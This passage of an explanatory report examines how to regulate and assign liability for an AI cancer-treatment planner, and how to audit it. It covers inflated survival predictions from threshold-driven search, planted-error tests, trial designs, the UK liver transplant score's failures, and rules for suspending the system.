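Medical devices may become exempt from most of these duties. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise medical-device law and change how the AI Act lists it. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains that devices would formally stay under the Act but no longer have to meet its high-risk requirements, though the Commission could reinstate some of them. MedTech Europe, an industry association, reports that the Omnibus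 kept the two sets of rules in parallel, and the association now wants the revision of device law to resolve the overlap. According to *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), Germany's TÜV association was still warning against removing medical devices from the AI Act in September 2026.

### Who answers for a badly chosen threshold

Neither the FDA guidance nor the AI Act settles who must compensate a patient harmed by a bad threshold. Suppose a physician sets the threshold at 75% for a patient whose plans offer a true survival chance of about 60%, and the search returns one of the rare harmful combinations from the earlier example. The physician chose the threshold and approved the plan. The developer built a predictor that gave the harmful plan an 85% chance of survival, and allowed a threshold of 75% without a warning. The hospital bought the system and may have trained its doctors to use that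 threshold.

A fair division of responsibility would depend on who could have prevented each mistake. The developer is best placed to estimate the predictor's errors and work out when a threshold is too demanding. Developers can also look for dangers before doctors use a system. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) did this for the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, where they defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment.

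The hospital can examine the evidence for a system before buying it and limit the range of thresholds that doctors may enter. Murray and colleagues offer clinicians a checklist for studies of such systems, which includes whether the developers compared their system with a sensible simple rule. They fault the vasopressin study because its simple rules started the drug later than current evidence supports. The physician is best placed to judge whether a plan suits the patient and whether the patient wants it.

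Courts may divide responsibility differently. American malpractice law generally compares a doctor's conduct with what a competent colleague would have done, but doctors have no established practice for choosing a survival threshold. A physician who approves an unusual plan probably takes a greater legal risk than one who gives standard treatment. The developer could argue that the physician made an independent decision, and the physician could reply that they had no way to check the prediction.

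In the EU, a 2024 directive extends product liability to software, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It remains unclear whether a product is defective if it lets a user enter a threshold that makes its predictions unreliable.

### Whether physician control protects patients

The simulated ward partly supports physician control, because doctors there stopped most extreme doses. They also asked for a second opinion in 57% of cases after unsafe advice, compared with 40% before seeing any advice. A physician may notice frailty that the model's records omit, and can reject a plan with little loss when a good standard treatment exists. The physician can also set a modest threshold, which ends the search before over-optimisation does much damage. *Cognitive Overload by Algorithm*, which describes a simulation of AI leading the care of a child with a diabetic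 emergency, concludes that a human clinician must remain the ultimate decision-maker.

The opposing argument is that physicians are made responsible for a prediction they cannot check. Their review works best for catching allergies and extreme doses, but it adds less there because software can also catch these with fixed rules. The legal exemption in the United States depends on physicians not relying mainly on the software, which gives developers a reason to present the physician as the real decision-maker. The threshold strengthens that impression because the record shows that the physician asked for 70% predicted survival and approved a plan that reached it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes automation bias as a transfer of responsibility from clinicians to algorithms. With a physician-set threshold, the software may take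 over much of the judgement while the physician is still blamed for mistakes.

Physician control therefore helps guard against visibly dangerous plans but is only a weak safeguard against inflated predictions. Giving physicians better information could strengthen it, and researchers could test this in a simulated ward like the one Festor and colleagues used. They would need to include plausible plans with inflated predictions, let half the physicians set the threshold themselves, and show some of them the number of plans tried and the corrected survival figure.

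## How to audit the system against patient outcomes

A hospital can tell whether predicted survival is inflated by following a few hundred patients, but a physician cannot tell from a single plan. The audit has to test the proposer, predictor, search, threshold and physician together, because the combination can fail even when each part passes its own tests.

Testing the predictor alone on past patients would miss the nine-point overstatement in the running example (72% predicted, 63% true), which appears only in the plans that pass the 70% threshold. This overstatement can grow even if the predictor stays the same, because a new language model may propose more unusual plans or a hospital may start using higher thresholds. A new audit is needed after either change.

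### What the log has to contain

An ordinary patient record contains the treatment given but none of the plans that a search rejected. The log should therefore hold:

- every candidate plan in full, with its score, its search round and the number of similar past patients who received it
- the total number of rounds, the version of each model, the prompt, and the patient data available at the time (a language model may write different plans on a second run, so nobody could reconstruct the search later)
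- the threshold, who set it, and the time and reason for each change
- the plan and figures that the physician saw, the decision, and the reason for any override
- the treatment the patient received, since, as Zhao points out, a record may show an order and not its delivery
- the date of death or last contact, side effects, days in hospital and the patient's own reports.

The rejected plans are worth storing because an auditor can use them to work out which plan the search would have returned at a threshold of 65%, or whether a milder plan scored almost as well. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* proposes this kind of tracking as the technical basis for continuous audits.

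### Comparing predicted with actual survival

The central test takes the patients who received a plan the search selected, and compares the share alive after a year with the average prediction. Suppose the predictions average 72% and true survival is 63%. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, the hospital needs

n = [1.96 × √(0.72 × 0.28) + 0.84 × √(0.63 × 0.37)]² ÷ (0.72 − 0.63)² ≈ 205 patients

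each followed for a year. About 148 of the 205 would be alive if the predictions were right, and about 129 if true survival were 63%. A gap of 15 points would need only 75 patients, but a gap of five points would need about 650.

Auditors should run the test separately for plans just above the threshold, because these are often the plans that took the most searching to find. Suppose 300 of a hospital's 400 patients are fairly healthy, and the first or second plan tried for each passes easily, with a prediction one point too high. For the other 100, the search tries dozens of plans, and its predictions are nine points too high. The average gap across all 400 is three points, which would take about 1,640 patients to detect. Grouping patients by the number of plans tried would also separate the short searches from the long ones.

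Physician overrides can also hide the problem. Suppose the search selects plans for 300 patients with a predicted survival of 72% and a true survival of 63%. Physicians recognise that 60 patients are too frail for their selected plans, on which only 40% of them would survive, and treat them differently. Among the other 240, 69% survive, so the predictions look only three points too high. That figure is correct for the accepted plans and is evidence that the overrides are useful, but it would mislead a hospital that then relied less on its physicians. The audit should therefore also report outcomes for overridden patients, although nobody can observe how they would have fared on the rejected plans.

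Even a few missing outcomes can make the survival rate noticeably less certain. If 129 of the 205 patients are known to be alive and ten are untraceable, true survival could be from 63% to 68%. Linking the log to a national death register would settle most of these cases.

If the system predicted 72% survival and the hospital finds 63%, the predictions were too high. The hospital still needs a comparison group to find out whether the patients would have done better on another treatment, since their survival under standard care might have been 60% or 66%. It needs one even when predicted and observed survival match, because the system can still do harm, as the earlier model of fit and frail patients showed.

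### Checks before patients are exposed

Developers can find out how readily the search exploits errors by planting one. They copy the predictor, make the copy give 85% to every plan that contains a chosen marker, such as a rarely used drug, and run the whole loop on old patient records. Nobody receives the resulting plans. The developers then count how often the marker appears in the plans the loop returns. If it appears in 2% of proposals, and the other plans are as in the running example, the results are:

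| Threshold | Share of proposed plans with the planted error | Share of returned plans with it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 4% |
| 65% | 2% | 9% |
| 70% | 2% | 32% |
| 75% | 2% | 80% |

A developer could use such a table to cap the thresholds that physicians may enter. The developer could also repeat the test with a support rule switched on. If the rule works, the share should fall to almost zero. Smaller errors on common treatments are harder to stop. If the copy adds five points to the predicted survival for a drug that appears in 30% of proposals, that drug will appear in about 66% of the plans that pass a 70% threshold. A support rule will not remove the drug because doctors use it often.

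Planted errors test only how the loop handles the errors someone thought to plant. Gutman and colleagues recommend a broader simulation, in which researchers keep the real patients and treatments but generate artificial outcomes for every option. They then know the best treatment for each patient and can check whether the method finds it and estimates its value correctly. In Gutman and colleagues' own simulation, where lower scores were better, doctors' choices scored −0.08, the best possible policy −0.52, and most of the learned policies between −0.39 and −0.45. Doubly robust estimates came close to the true scores. Simple weighting of past patients did badly in one case. It gave −0.80 to a policy whose true score was −0.34, which made that policy look better than the best possible one. The simulation included no hidden confounding, so real data would be harder.

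Gutman and colleagues also warn against using the same model to choose treatments and to estimate their value. In the running example, a second model whose errors were independent of the first's would score the chosen plans at about 63% on average, revealing the whole nine-point overstatement. But two models trained on the same records will share some errors. If 60% of the error variance were common to both, the second model would give about 69% and reveal only a third of the overstatement. Training the second model on another hospital's records would make it more useful.

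Developers should also test how the recommendations change with the settings. They might run the search on the same 200 past patients with thresholds of 68%, 70% and 72%, with one-year and three-year horizons, and with different weights for side effects. They need to repeat the search with identical settings too, because a language model's output varies between runs. If 10% of plans differ between identical runs and 40% differ when the threshold moves by two points, the threshold affects treatment more than most physicians would expect. Zhao argues that when small changes in the reward produce very different policies, the goal was badly specified and none of the policies can be reported as the best. The vasopressin study varied its discount factor only between 0.90 and 0.99, and Murray and colleagues suggest trying values as low as 0.5 to 0.7 to separate the drug's near-term effects from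 its long-term ones.

Negative controls are tests in which the system should find no effect. One is to score the same plan twice, first with the drugs' brand names and then with their generic names. Another is to shuffle the survival times among the training patients, retrain the predictor and run the search. Shuffling removes any real relation between treatment and survival, so any rise in predicted survival during the search comes from noise. If the search raises predictions by 10 points on the shuffled data and 12 on the real data, most of the 12 points are probably noise.

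A system can perform well on average and still fail for one group of patients. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that detects hip fractures on X-rays. Its overall error rate was 2.5%, but auditors who read through the errors noticed many patients with abnormal bones or joints. They labelled all such cases and found an error rate of 50% among them. Auditors would not have found this group by splitting the results by age, sex or hospital, and nobody had labelled it beforehand. For a treatment planner, auditors could read through the cases of patients who died early despite a high predicted chance of survival and look for something they share. Liu and colleagues caution that such findings need confirming in a larger sample, because a search through many small groups will turn up some bad results by chance.

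### The evidence ladder

Zhao's review of reinforcement learning in healthcare, published in September 2026, ranks evidence in six levels. The last column of the table applies these levels to a system that plans cancer treatment.

| Rung | Question | Work for a cancer planner |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the problem match the clinical decision? | Patients and doctors agree on outcomes, horizon and exclusions |
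| Identification | Can past data support the comparison? | Check overlap between treatments, confounding and missing records |
| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | Estimate its value several ways and compare it with simple rules |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Plant errors, vary settings, examine patient groups |
| Prospective study | Does it help in real care? | Silent trial, then a randomised comparison |
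| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Keep the log, repeat the survival test, apply suspension rules |

Evidence at a higher rung does not make up for missing evidence at a lower one. Zhao asks each study to name the highest rung it has reached, so that nobody mistakes a simulation for clinical validation. No prospective study has been reported for any of the cancer planners described earlier, although two are already public web applications.

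The ladder is a framework for judging evidence, and nobody has shown that reaching higher rungs makes systems do better. It is useful here mainly because it separates the fourth rung from the fifth. Everything up to stress testing, including off-policy evaluation, uses old records or simulations. The test of predicted against actual survival needs patients who received plans that the search chose, so it can begin only on the fifth rung.

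### What each kind of trial can establish

In a silent trial, the system runs on current patients but nobody treating them sees its output. The hospital learns whether the data arrive in time, how many rounds a typical search takes, how often no plan passes, and how often the result differs from the doctors' choice. It learns little about inflated predictions, because patients receive the selected plan only when their doctors chose it independently. Those plans will mostly be ordinary ones with plenty of past data, so the trial will rarely test the unusual plans that worry an auditor.

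The most direct way to establish whether the loop as a whole helps is a randomised trial that assigns some patients to physicians who use the planner and others to usual care. Murray and colleagues compare implementation studies of AI tools to the phase 3 trials that new drugs go through. In the running example, searching with a 70% threshold raises true one-year survival from 60% to about 63%. Detecting that gain with 80% power would take roughly 8,300 patients, about 40 times as many as the test of predictions. If the planner and the physician chose the same plan for half the patients, the average gain would halve and the trial would need about four times as many patients. It would be more efficient to run the planner for everyone and randomise only the patients for whom the planner and the physician disagree.

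Physicians who treat patients in both groups may start to imitate the planner. A cluster-crossover trial reduces this by having whole hospitals alternate between periods with and without the planner, as 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho did with two rules for starting vasopressin. Patients in one hospital tend to have similar outcomes, so each patient adds less information. With 50 patients per hospital in each period and plausible correlations (0.02 within a period and 0.015 between periods), this design needs about 1.2 times as many patients as individual randomisation, compared with about twice as many for a trial that keeps each hospital in one group throughout. However, physicians in a crossover trial may keep using what they learned from the planner after it is switched off, which would make it look less effective than it is.

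Zhao also describes micro-randomised trials, which randomise the same person many times. They suit small, frequent decisions, such as sending phone messages, but are of little use for a course of chemotherapy.

The comparative trials should measure more than survival at the date the system uses for its predictions. A system tuned to one-year survival might improve it while lowering three-year survival, so follow-up has to continue past the date used for tuning. Patients should report side effects and quality of life themselves, since clinicians in the RTOG 0617 radiotherapy trial recorded few of the differences that patients described. Days in hospital, treatment abandoned early and the share of patients who refuse the plan would show some of the burden on patients. The trials should also record how long physicians take to review a plan and how often they override it.

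### Audit and reporting frameworks

Liu and colleagues adapted their medical audit from a general method for auditing AI. The auditors first define the system's intended use and impact. They then map how the system and the clinical task could fail, collect documents and data, test the system, and decide what to do about the results. They rank risks by severity and likelihood. In the hip-fracture audit, the auditors scored each from 1 to 4. A severity of 4 meant the error could cause injury or death, and a likelihood of 4 meant it happened several times a day. A third factor is how easily staff would notice the error, but the hip-fracture auditors left it out because most of the errors would have been hard to notice. An inflated survival prediction would also be hard to notice, so it would rank near the top of the list of risks for a cancer planner.

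A hospital can do much of this audit without the model's code, provided the developer lets it submit test cases and see the results. The hospital can require closer supervision, exclude a group of patients or stop using the system, but it cannot retrain the model.

Three reporting guidelines cover clinical studies of AI:

- SPIRIT-AI (2020) sets out what the protocol of a randomised trial should contain, including how staff will handle the system's inputs and outputs.
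- CONSORT-AI (2020) covers the report of the finished trial. Both guidelines require an analysis of errors.
- DECIDE-AI (2022) is for small early studies in live care. It has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones, and asks how often users disagreed with the system, why, and whether anyone modified it during the study.

*Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, a review from October 2026, still relies on these three and argues that radiotherapy researchers should document from the start how clinicians review and override recommendations. The newer TRIPOD-AI covers studies that develop prediction models.

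Studies that follow these guidelines are easier to judge but not necessarily sound. The vasopressin study followed TRIPOD-AI, as Murray and colleagues note, but its reward still favoured the drug. None of DECIDE-AI's 27 items covers how many options a system tried before it made a recommendation, so a study could comply fully and still omit the number an auditor of a planning loop needs most.

### The UK's liver transplant score

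The best-documented failure of a deployed system like this one comes from organ transplantation. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* reports that since 2018 the UK has offered most donated livers according to the Transplant Benefit Score, which uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. The algorithm predicts how long each patient would live with the liver and without it, and the patient with the largest difference gets the first offer. It counts only the first five years, so a 30-year-old who would live for decades after a transplant gets no credit for the years after the fifth.

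Researchers calculated the score for 1,808 people assessed at Edinburgh's transplant unit, using synthetic data for the details they lacked. The medians were:

| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UK score) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Predicted benefit | 706 days | 1,317 days |

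Equally ill patients therefore had very different chances of being offered a liver. Before the change, people aged 26 to 39 waited about 40 days longer than those over 60. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits* reports that the gap has since grown to more than 200 days.

The score also wrongly predicted that a patient with cancer would live longer than an otherwise identical patient without it, as Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) pointed out in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. Patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score in its first three years, and a revision followed in 2022. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the developers had fitted separate models to patients with and without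 cancer, using different data. The fault was easy to miss because neither model looked wrong by itself. Simulating patients and switching their cancer status exposed it. Testing the complete system before use could have exposed it too.

The age problem could be found without an audit. A patient group objected to the five-year limit in 2015, three years before the system went live. The developers had chosen five years because longer follow-up data were not readily available. Narayanan and colleagues add that physicians could not override the score and patients could not appeal.

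Deaths on the waiting list fell under the scheme, and follow-up studies found that it saved more lives than the system it replaced. In response to the criticism, NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, said that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 by other routes. But an auditor who tracked only waiting-list deaths would have reported a success and missed both the shift away from younger patients and the exclusion of patients with cancer.

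### How recommendations contaminate later data

Once physicians use a planner, its recommendations affect the records that developers will use to train the next version. Suppose treatments A and B work equally well. Of 1,000 patients, half are fit, with 80% one-year survival on either treatment, and half are frail, with 40%. The planner recommends A to everyone. Physicians follow this recommendation for all the fit patients but give B to half of the frail ones.

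| | Fit patients | Frail patients | Alive at one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 500 | 250 | 500 of 750 (67%) |
| Treatment B | 0 | 250 | 100 of 250 (40%) |

A model retrained on these records without a measure of frailty would estimate A's advantage at 27 points. The planner would then recommend A with more confidence because of an error that the physicians' good judgement had produced. Self-fulfilling predictions add to the problem, as does the gradual disappearance of treatments the planner never recommends. Doctors may also copy the system's forecasts into their notes, where a language model could later treat them as clinical opinion.

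Retraining corrects one kind of mistake. If the planner overrates an unusual plan and 50 patients receive it, retraining on the deaths among them will lower the plan's predicted survival, but too late to help those patients.

Developers can use the log to limit the damage. They can mark every record in which the planner influenced treatment, and include the reason for each override as a variable, since "too frail" is the information missing in the example. They should also set aside older records that no recommendation influenced, and use them for testing. The cleanest new data would come from randomising a small share of consenting patients between two plans that the system rates as acceptable and the physician approves. After retraining, the hospital has to repeat the audit, because the search will select for the new predictor's errors instead of the old ones.

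### When to suspend the system

According to *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare*, a review from October 2026, there are no formal rules on how often hospitals must audit such systems and no agreed list of who should take part. Each hospital has to settle this with the developer. Liu and colleagues recommend "hard stop" thresholds, minimum levels of performance fixed in advance. If the system falls below one, staff withdraw it at once, without having to debate the decision while patients are at risk.

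A hospital could check one-year survival after every 50 patients. Testing four times at the usual 5% level would raise the chance of a false alarm to about 13%, so each check needs a stricter limit. If predicted survival averaged 72%, the hospital would expect 36 of the first 50 patients to be alive after a year, and it might suspend the system if 28 or fewer were. If the predictions were accurate, this rule would trigger about 1% of the time. If true survival were 45%, it would trigger about 95% of the time. If true survival were 63%, it would trigger only about 20% of the time, so detecting a nine-point shortfall reliably would take more patients.

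It would also come late. A hospital that starts four patients a week will have begun treating about 200 more by the time the first 50 have been followed for a year. It therefore needs rules that can act within weeks:

- Suspend the system immediately if any plan that breaks an absolute exclusion reaches a physician.
- Suspend it if deaths in the first 90 days, or severe side effects, exceed a limit set from the predictions and past care.
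- Pause new searches if the typical number of plans tried, the share of plans with little support or the override rate moves outside the range seen in the silent trial.
- Pause after any change to the proposer, predictor or permitted thresholds, until the planted-error test has been repeated.
- Pause if the hospital cannot trace the outcomes of more than a small share of patients, such as 5%.

Suspending the system can also do harm if staff have come to depend on it, so the hospital needs a standard way of planning treatment to fall back on. The hospital should not automatically stop plans that patients are already receiving. Their oncologists should review each case, starting with the patients whose plans the system searched longest to find.
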